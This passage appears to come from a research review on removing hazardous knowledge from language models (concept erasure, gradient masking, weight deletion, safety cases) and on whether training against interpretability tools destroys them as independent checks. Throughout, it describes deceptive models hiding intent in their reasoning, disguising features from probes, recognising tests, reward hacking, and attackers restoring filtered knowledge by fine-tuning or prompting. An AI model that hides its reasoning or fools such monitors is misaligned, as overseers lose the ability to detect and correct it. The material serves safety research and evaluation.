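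Nonlinear erasure is harder to guarantee. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that nonlinear classifiers could still partly recover attributes after earlier nonlinear methods, even some that fine-tune the language model itself. Its own method minimises a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when the activations contain no information about the attribute. But it estimates this measure from a finite sample and lowers it by ordinary optimisation, so how close it gets to zero still has to be measured. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also describes the guarantees of earlier nonlinear methods as limited. It derives its own guarantee by assuming that its representation is independent of the concept and still allows exact reconstruction of the input. *LEACE* conjectures that no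 edit can stop every nonlinear reader without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

Erasing a concept at one layer also changes the activations at all later layers. Erasers fitted separately to the original model may therefore fail when a developer applies them together. *LEACE* fits them in order, each on the activations that the previous erasers have already changed. Removing parts of speech from every layer of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model in this way raised its prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.62. (Grammar is an extreme choice, since a language model needs it for nearly everything.)

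These experiments edited models whose weights stayed fixed. During fine-tuning, every weight update can shift the class averages, so an eraser fitted at the start may soon stop equalising them. Refitting it continually would make the averages equal again on the latest sample, but *LEACE* leaves open whether gradient descent would then learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

### What masking and deletion ensure

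With Selective Gradient Masking, a labelled example does not directly change the protected weights. Once the reserved weights are deleted, what they had learned plays no part in the finished model. This second guarantee, unlike the projection's, applies to the model people will use.

The assumptions have exceptions even here. Shilov and colleagues treat the small weights in the normalisation layers as shared, and also the embeddings in their bilingual experiment. In Roland and colleagues' main experiments, the rest of the network also learned from some of the labelled text, so the strict statement is false for those models, although the measured separation was good.

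Developers have a reason to relax the rule, because with strict masking the complete Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before deletion. An ordinary model could have matched it with 85% less compute. With a looser version of the rule, that figure was 30%. After deletion, it was 88% for the looser version, 99% for strict masking and 95% for the weak filter. A company that wants to sell biology knowledge to trusted laboratories might prefer the looser version, but it would give up the exact statement.

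Labelled examples can also influence protected weights indirectly. In the toy model of forest stories, training on the labelled stories first kept the unlabelled ones from changing the ordinary weights, and absorption depends on this effect. The influence is helpful here, but because of it the finished model isn't equivalent to one that never saw the labelled data.

### Rebuilding what was withheld

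A model that had never seen any hazardous documents could still work out some of their content. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, gave some chess models only check-free games to learn from. When a king first came under attack in an unseen game, the legal reply these models ranked highest matched the move actually played 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models also trained on games with check. The models had learned which replies were good from their general experience of chess.

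The models had not learned the rule itself as well. In a related experiment, the text a model read still included the replies to check, but the model got no training signal for predicting them. It put 48% of its probability on moves that would be legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. When the training signal returned, chess models needed less than 1% of the data they would have needed from scratch, or 3.1–7.5% counting the steps that restored the optimiser's state. A scrambled version of the rule, equally hard to learn from scratch, took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one, so the models had learned something relevant to check.

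Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, seem to find the opposite. They filtered medical text out of the training data one token at a time and found that this worked better in larger models, where reaching a given performance on medicine took up to 7,000 times the compute. Marosi and Antal's results suggest that both findings are right, because as a model improves overall, filtering leaves a wider gap in its knowledge but closing that gap takes less data. They cite Rathi and Radford's own finding that fine-tuning with less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens restored the missing medical ability.

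Filtering and deletion also don't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that their filtered models could still use hazardous biological information in the prompt.

### The documents that nobody labelled

The exact statement about masking covers labelled examples, so its value depends on the labels. The classifier that Shilov and colleagues cite has 44% precision (the share of flagged text that is hazardous) and 98% recall (the share of hazardous text that it flags), and it flagged about 8% of the training data. Applied to a trillion tokens, these figures give:

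- 80 billion flagged tokens
- about 35 billion flagged tokens that are truly hazardous, and 45 billion that are harmless
- about 0.7 billion hazardous tokens that the classifier missed

The last figure follows because the 35 billion are 98% of all the hazardous text, so the total is about 36 billion. Filtering and strict masking treat the three groups as follows.

| Text | Filtering | Masking, then deletion |
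|---|---|---|
| 35 billion hazardous tokens, flagged | The model never sees them | Only the reserved weights learn from them directly, and the developer deletes those weights |
| 45 billion harmless tokens, flagged | The model loses them | Much of what they teach disappears with the reserved weights |
| 0.7 billion hazardous tokens, missed | The whole model learns from them | The whole model learns from them, but absorption may keep much of the knowledge in the reserved weights |

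In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual test, leakage was between 0.5% and 2% for the largest model. At that rate, the remaining weights would learn about as much from the 0.7 billion missed tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 4 to 14 million tokens. The training procedure does not guarantee this rate for a larger model or a harder subject.

If leakage stayed that low, a developer could also use a classifier that flags less harmless text but misses more hazardous text. Missing 30% of the hazardous text would leave about 11 billion hazardous tokens unlabelled. At 2% leakage, they would count as about 220 million, still fewer than the 0.7 billion that the original filter lets through.

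The numbers in this calculation are only illustrative. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was a list of 6,178 keywords, and it flagged any document containing at least two of them. They measured its precision on a test set in which 36% of the documents were hazardous and many of the rest were ordinary biology papers. On the web, where hazardous text is much rarer, precision is probably far lower. The 8% is also a share of documents, not tokens. If only 1% of a trillion tokens were hazardous, a classifier with 98% recall would miss 0.2 billion hazardous tokens.

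A keyword list also has systematic gaps, because it misses documents that avoid its vocabulary, such as a forum post that describes a laboratory method in everyday words. Ward and colleagues distinguish random labelling errors from the systematic blind spots of their own monitors. Most of the evidence for low leakage comes from random errors, where the missed examples resemble the labelled ones, as absorption requires.

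Filtering may also work better with imperfect labels than the calculation suggests. Rathi and Radford report that it can tolerate noisy labels if the developer uses enough compute for pretraining.

### Methods that offer only measurements

Preventative steering, representation-based losses and probe rewards have no comparable theorem about the finished model. With steering, the developer knows exactly which vector was added to the activations during training, but has to test what the weights learned in response. A representation-based loss can reach zero on the training text and still be large on other text. O'Brien and colleagues describe circuit breakers as trying to erase all linearly encoded information about harmful examples, but the method doesn't guarantee this, because the rotation in the earlier example satisfies its loss without erasing anything.

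| Method | What holds exactly | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | No gradient passes back along the chosen directions at the chosen layers during training | Whether these are the right directions, whether the concept has other encodings, and how the model behaves without the projection |
| Linear concept erasure | No linear predictor beats a constant on the eraser's fitting data | New data, differences within groups, nonlinear encodings and later layers |
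| Strict gradient masking | Labelled examples send no gradient to the protected weights | Unlabelled examples, shared weights and indirect influence |
| Deletion | The removed weights play no part in the finished model | What the other weights know, and what they can rebuild or read in a prompt |
| Preventative steering | Nothing about the finished model | Its behaviour on every input |
| Representation-based loss | Nothing beyond the measured loss on particular inputs | Other inputs, and whether the behaviour changed along with the activations |
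| Probe reward | With a frozen copy, the score of a response depends only on the text | Whether text with a high score is honest or correct |

### Structural facts in a safety case

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It does not have to rest on a single proof, so partial facts about a model's structure can be useful because they rule out some of the ways the argument could fail.

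Suppose a company wants to show that its public chatbot can't give much help with dangerous virology. If it relies on refusals, the knowledge is still in the model, and the company has to argue that nobody will find a way past them. If it has deleted a virology module, it can start with facts that are easy to check, and the remaining doubts are specific enough to test. An auditor can confirm that the module's weights are missing from the model on the company's servers, and can run the training code on a labelled batch to check that the protected weights receive a gradient of exactly zero.

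The company would have to estimate how much hazardous text the labels missed. In the trillion-token example, 0.7 billion missed tokens would make up 0.08% of the unflagged text. If all documents were equally long, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged documents would contain two or three hazardous ones on average. If reviewers found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the hazardous share was below about 0.1%, which is up to 0.9 billion tokens. Showing that it was below 0.01% would take a sample of about 30,000 documents with no hazardous ones. The company would also have to measure leakage for its own model and subject, using documents like the ones its classifier misses.

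It would then need to test how quickly the model relearns the subject. Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens per subject in their test, while O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million. Marosi and Antal found that relearning takes less training as models improve, so a reassuring result for one model may not hold for its successor. Some extrapolation is still possible. In the same work, they used chess models with up to 431 million parameters to predict how far withholding a skill would set back models with 1.28 billion and 3 billion.

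Tests also have to combine attacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped against hazardous information supplied in the prompt, where filtering was weak. But none of the defences they tried, alone or together, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information. Roland and colleagues argue that removing knowledge is still worthwhile even if a model can rederive it from a prompt, because a developer who keeps the weights private can watch for the material in what users submit. That developer's safety case then depends on monitoring as well as deletion, and a developer who releases the weights cannot rely on such monitoring.

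A case like this is much harder to build for honesty, because there may be no recognisable set of documents for reviewers to sample. Reviewers would learn little from knowing that a projection blocked some gradients during training until they had tested how the model behaves without the projection.

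## Does training on internals use up interpretability as an independent check?

No training method described so far guarantees an honest model, so a developer who wants to claim that a model is honest has to examine it after training. Its behaviour is weak evidence, because a dishonest model may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Interpretability tools might provide stronger evidence, and some researchers value them so highly for this purpose that they think developers should never train on them.

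### The most forbidden technique

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the basic argument in a 2022 essay, since edited and published as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He expects that optimising a model against a detector of bad thoughts will produce some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Losing the detector would matter, he explains, because an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, including about how much it understands.

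The same essay gives a reason why detection alone is unsatisfying. Knowing that a model is planning something terrible doesn't tell a developer how to build an equally capable model that isn't. A developer whose detection tool keeps flagging its models therefore has a motive to start training on the tool's output.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. Byrnes quotes his statement in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. A model produces an output $X$ by a method $M$, and researchers study $M$ with a technique $T$. Mowshowitz would let developers train on $X$ but never on $M$ or $T$, because they need $T$ to find out when the model misbehaves. He expects a model trained on $T$ to learn to obscure its thinking in exactly the cases where developers most need to understand it.

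The best-known evidence concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in this reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent.

A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explains why internals might deserve more protection than outputs. A developer who has trained on behaviour can still check earlier steps in the process that caused it, first the written reasoning and then the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the signs of bad behaviour disappear, there is no earlier step left to check. This is the argument for using interpretability as a test set, a plan that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

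We can't tell from Yudkowsky's argument or Mowshowitz's how much disguise a given amount of training will produce. Another contributor to the debate thinks this depends on how well a model can disguise a feature without impairing its own thinking, and on how strongly the rest of training favours the penalised behaviour. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so ordinary training may keep bringing it back, and a penalty from a linear probe would probably teach the model to disguise it. A habit that doesn't help the model do anything should be easier to remove.

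### What a clean result is worth

Suppose half of a company's candidate models are deceptive, and its interpretability check misses 10% of the deceptive models and never flags an honest one. Out of 100 candidates, 50 honest models and 5 deceptive ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 5/55, or about 9%, chance of being deceptive.

The company now trains its models on the check. This cuts the number of deceptive models to 30, but the check now misses 60% of them. The 70 honest models pass, along with 18 deceptive ones, so a model that passes has an 18/88, or about 20%, chance of being deceptive. Fewer models are deceptive overall, but a model that passes is more likely to be deceptive than one that passed before the training.

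In general, if a share $d$ of the models is deceptive and the check misses a share $m$ of those, the odds that a passing model is deceptive are

$$\frac{d}{1-d}\times m$$

Training on the check pays off, by this measure, only if it divides the first factor by more than it multiplies the second. Here it divides the odds of deception by 2.3, from 1 to 3/7, but multiplies the miss rate by 6. Other numbers give a different verdict:

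| Deceptive models | Miss rate of the check | Probability that a passing model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no training on the check) | 10% | 9% |
| 30% | 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 23% | 9% |
| 30% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

In the last row, the training ruined the check completely but was still worth doing, because it removed nearly all the deception. However, the company can't use the ruined check to find out that it is in this row. If it knows that 30% of its models are deceptive, but the miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, then the probability that a passing model is deceptive could be anywhere from 4% to 30%.

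The quality of the original check matters too. If it had missed 80% of deceptive models, a model that passed would still have had a 44% chance of being deceptive. Using the check in training would then be an improvement if it cut the share of deceptive models to 30%, even if the check became useless. But training on a check that misses most deception can do little to make a model honest, so such a large cut would be surprising.

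A developer can make a check less reliable without using it in a loss or a reward. Suppose the developer compares two training recipes that each produce 50% deceptive models. The check misses 10% of the deceptive models from one recipe and 60% of those from the other. If all the honest models pass, the pass rates are 55% and 80%. Choosing the recipe with the higher pass rate means choosing the one whose deception is harder to detect, and about 38% of its passing models are deceptive. Keeping a tool out of training therefore protects it only if the developer also limits how often its results influence the next attempt.

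### Nanda: every training signal is a proxy

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda objects to treating internals as a special case. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. By current convention, he says, it is fine to train on a model's behaviour and bad to train on its chain of thought, while hardly anyone trains on its internals. He sees no fundamental reason to draw the line there, and thinks where it should go depends on facts that nobody has established.

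He also thinks that internals could express some goals better than outputs can. A developer may want a model to do the right thing for the right reasons, and not only because it detects that it is being watched. Two models that differ in this respect can give identical answers throughout training. A reward based on those answers can't favour either model, but a signal from their activations might.

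Nanda's other reply is that interpretability hasn't yet been shown to work as a test set. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regards the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, as experimental. He suspects that the company in the invented example starts with something closer to the poor check than to the good one.

The commenter who made the point about looking further back argues that critics are not applying a double standard, because training on behaviour leaves other things to examine. That answer works only if those other things are informative, so the dispute again depends on how good the tools are.

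Nanda draws an analogy with the chain of thought. It took experiments to reveal a big difference between training on final answers and training on written reasoning, which look much alike at first glance. He takes this as a reason to do the research on internals before forbidding anything. The analogy is also a reason for caution in the meantime, since the same commenter says that Anthropic at first simply trained on the chain of thought.

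The harm to later audits may also depend on what the developer trains for. Nanda guesses that using internals to teach a coding style, or to suit a user's language and culture, would do much less harm than using them to make a model safe. Reward hacking is hard to classify because preventing it serves both kinds of goal, and he thinks training against it might damage the ability to detect deception in general.

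### Kokotajlo: keep some measures in reserve

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, would allow some training on internals. According to a 2026 review of the debate on LessWrong, his rule is roughly that developers should keep some measure of alignment that they don't train on, and should also avoid training on anything remotely similar to it. On this view, a developer may train on outputs, reasoning or internals, but not on all three.

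Applying the rule means deciding which measures are similar. The review points out that two measures can be related in different ways. They may have the same blind spots from the start, or training against one may degrade the other. The invented example shows how much this matters. After training on the first check, 18 of the 88 passing models were deceptive. Suppose the company has held out a second check that misses 20% of all deceptive models:

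- If the two checks' misses are unrelated, a model that passes both is deceptive with probability 5%.
- If every model that the second check misses is also one that the first misses, the probability is 8%.
- If the training has degraded both checks so that they miss the same 60%, it is still 20%.

If the company had trained on neither check and used both as tests, the probability would have been 2%, assuming the checks' misses were unrelated. So the rule preserves a useful check, but training on the other one still makes the testing weaker.

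The review argues that training against probes leaves developers with more independent checks than training against chain-of-thought monitors does. A developer can hold out probes fitted to other data or other layers, and fit new ones afterwards. If training moves a computation out of the written reasoning and into the activations, no monitor that reads the reasoning will find it. People also read reasoning directly, which they can't do with activations, so a penalty on activations doesn't spoil anything human readers were using. The review concedes that a probe penalty can change the text too. It considers the disguises seen so far, such as presenting a hardcoded answer as good engineering, fairly easy to spot by reading, but a more capable model might be subtler.

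### Byrnes: separate what a system believes from what it wants

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks straightforward training on interpretability is almost certainly a very bad idea for them, unless the tools become good enough to detect every problematic thought, which he considers unlikely. His essay defends a different design, modelled on the human brain.

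Byrnes uses compassion as an example. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. Byrnes infers that something in the brain reads a person's beliefs and turns the result into a reward. The brain therefore already does a kind of training on internals, and compassion usually survives it.

He explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified model, the brain scores a thought or plan as

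$$\text{value}=d\cdot b$$

where $b$ is the activity that represents the plan, and $d$ is what the person has learned to want. Rewards change $d$, while $b$ changes when the person's predictions turn out wrong. If a detector reads $b$ and influences the reward, the update goes to $d$, so no gradient trains $b$ to mislead the detector. A language model has no such division.

Byrnes later added a correction, saying that reward would not create a plan to deceive someone without setting off the alarm, but would make such a plan more common if the system happened to try one, as with the disguised cheat in the earlier programming example. The system could also earn a partial reward for a plan that partly avoids the alarm, then improve that plan step by step. Byrnes accepts that human social instincts are less reliable in practice than in theory, and he offers the design only as a direction worth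 studying.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests using gradient routing to build something similar in a neural network, so that rewards from an interpretability tool update only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether a developer could create them without making the model worse. The idea also has the weakness that Byrnes found in his own proposal.

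Another commenter proposes that the system learn by rewriting its own instructions in English instead of by adjusting weights. People read the instructions only after the run is over, then accept them, edit them or start again. Their reactions don't influence the run, so training doesn't reward the system for hiding things from them. This works only while people understand the instructions as well as the model does. If a developer restarts often enough, they are again selecting for instructions that look harmless.

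### Goodfire: choose what each example teaches

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes intervening before a model has learned anything that a detector would need to penalise. Its example is a text in which somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts would get better at arithmetic but also start talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the gradient down into labelled features, which show both lessons and several incidental ones, such as using encouraging language. The developer would then choose which lessons to keep. In a more ambitious version, a language model given a written set of principles would make this choice for every example.

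Goodfire acknowledges that simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns the habit another way. Similarly, Grant and colleagues found that removing the gradient along the evil vector barely reduced the trait. Goodfire says that other algorithms can make the selection without working against gradient descent. A critic in a forum discussion replies that this would remove the danger only if developers could correctly interpret every component of the gradient, because the model could otherwise learn the unwanted lesson through a component that nobody has understood.

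Goodfire suggests preserving an independent check by using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they need to use little compute, and sparse autoencoders and similar methods would suit them. A final test happens once before release and can take much longer, so it could use activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model on their own. The company calls all these solutions "currently hypothetical" and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

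It also acknowledges that the plan is limited because the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts. A change that breaks this assumption could defeat several of them at once. Goodfire is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships. But the experiments with secret words showed that an oracle can develop its own blind spot when researchers train it on the model it is supposed to inspect.

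Goodfire also sees intentional design as a way to give interpretability researchers a measurable target, which is whether a tool helps training produce the desired result. That would probably speed up work on the tools, but a tool's success in training wouldn't show that it can catch a deceptive model, which is a different task and needs its own tests.

### Who has to prove what

Nanda defends research on these methods but doesn't claim that developers should use them on their most capable models. He expects that fitting the methods into a large company's training system would be so much trouble that it won't happen soon without major gains. Some commenters on his essay disagree. One estimates that the changes would take a few days, and another points out that a probe's score could be added to the many rewards developers already use. Nanda grants that adding a score this way would be easier,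 but he still expects companies to resist the extra complexity.

The commenter who wants a held-out detector is worried because he expects companies to use a method that seems to stop reward hacking even if nobody has an uncompromised detector to confirm that it does. In his experience, companies assume that a useful method does no harm to monitoring until somebody shows that it does, which he calls an inverted burden of proof.

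Nanda replies that showing the harm would be easy, and that he would probably give the project to a junior researcher. He adds that critics would have to show more than a broken tool. They would also have to show either that the method is failing at its job and hiding the failure, or that the tool was useful for something important. That was easier to argue for the chain of thought, which anybody can read.

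This standard is reasonable for deciding whether to do an experiment, but too lenient for deciding whether to release a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that a safety case has to be defensible. The developer makes that case, so if it cites a clean reading from a tool, it should also show that the reading is still informative. Critics outside the company usually can't run the necessary tests, because they don't have the weights or the training records.

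Commercial incentives make the lenient standard more likely. The Cognitive Revolution podcast reports that Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. A commenter on Nanda's essay can't see how investors expect to profit unless Goodfire helps train frontier models. Nanda doubts this is the plan. He says there are only about five possible customers, and each could rediscover the methods for less than Goodfire would want to charge. He thinks companies that fine-tune open models are a more likely market, and also mentions scientific discovery. Goodfire's staff told the podcast that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today. The company has since announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and demonstrated the platform by using it to reproduce Goodfire's method of rewarding a model with probes.

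Model developers have an incentive to train on the check. In the invented example, doing so raises the number of models that pass from 55 to 88 in every hundred. This looks like progress to a company that has spent heavily on each model, but the models that pass are now more than twice as likely to be deceptive as before.

### Proposed safeguards

Researchers have tested some of the proposed ways to keep a check independent, but others rest on argument alone.

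| Safeguard | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Hold out some probes, or fit new ones after training | Tested in several short experiments, where these probes mostly kept working |
| Hold out a different kind of tool | Proposed, but none of the experiments described here tried it after training against a probe |
| Freeze the probe used in the loss | Tested; the probe's reading could fall while the behaviour remained, but new linear probes still detected harmfulness |
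| Run the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model | Tested on hallucinations, without a comparison run that used an unfrozen copy |
| Inspect and keep an earlier version that never trained on the tool | Argument only |
| Train on the tool last, with no further training for capabilities | Argument only |
| Disclose which tools training used | No experiment, though there is a case where missing information misled a researcher |

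The two proposals about timing come from a forum comment that compares training to natural selection. If a developer alternates between rewarding capability and penalising whatever a tool detects, each round removes the bad behaviour that the tool can detect and gives the rest a chance to spread. Applying the penalty only once, at the end of training, would avoid this. The commenter would also evaluate the model from before the penalty, trust the final model no more than that earlier version, and make both available.

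The check's results from before training can be surprisingly informative. In the invented example, the check flagged 45 of the 100 candidates before the company trained on it and passed the other 55. Suppose the training makes two in five deceptive models honest, whether or not the check had flagged them, and the check then misses 60% of the remaining deceptive ones. Of the 45 flagged models, 18 become honest and about 16 are still deceptive but now pass. Someone who sees only the final result would give every passing model a 20% probability of being deceptive. With the earlier results, that probability is 47% for a model that was flagged before training and only 3% for one that passed both times, or about 5% if the check misses the same models twice.

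This assumes that the later training doesn't make honest models deceptive, and that the company keeps the early results and acts on them. The commenter who proposed keeping both versions doubts that a company would shut down the final model over misbehavior found in the earlier one.

Another researcher in these discussions would group the tools by how much optimisation they face. Developers would train directly on almost none of them, use some to guide the choice of methods, and reserve the best for detecting alignment failures. A related suggestion is to go back to an earlier version of the model when a tool finds a problem and change the training recipe, instead of training away the symptoms. Both approaches put less optimisation pressure on the tools than a training penalty does, though changing the recipe until a tool stops finding problems still selects for models that pass its check.

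Disclosure would let outsiders judge how independent a check is. Without it, people can easily go wrong. *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique?* reports experiments on reasoning models, with a warning added later that the results probably arose mostly because developers had accidentally trained those models on their chains of thought. A useful disclosure would therefore cover accidents as well as deliberate choices. For each tool cited as evidence, developers would state whether the tool had entered a loss or reward, whether they had used it to choose between versions, and when they last fitted it to the model.

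### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain the clearest examples of interpretability being used close to a release decision. The February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a comprehensive alignment assessment. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview covers the model's internals in more depth. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through a version of the model saved during post-training, then used gradients to find the features that mattered for particular behaviour. The labels on these features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

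Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. An outside commentary notes that, by the company's own account, its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The commentary also describes a more telling case nine days later, involving Claude Opus 4.7. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, its deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. This interpretability result was evidence that ordinary behavioural tests were too favourable, but Anthropic called it moderately concerning and released the model.

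Training could easily spoil this kind of test. If a developer trained a model to have less activity along the direction that represents being tested, suppressing that direction would change little about the model's behaviour. The result would look reassuring even if the model recognised tests in some other way. A reader would need to know about such training to interpret the result.

Several checks in a system card may also be less independent than they look. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card as thorough but objects that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It adds that reading the chain of thought misses reasoning the model never writes down, and that the card underestimates how often the model recognises a test. As the critique says, these objections don't show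 that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. In June, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as a baseline in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and judged the new model's behaviour in alignment tests to be roughly comparable.

A description of white-box tests doesn't show whether the developer also trained on the features it tested. Roland and colleagues say that Anthropic has not used their removable modules in its production models, but this covers only one method. Readers would need an equally explicit statement about probes, persona vectors and losses on activations for each released model before treating a clean result as independent evidence.
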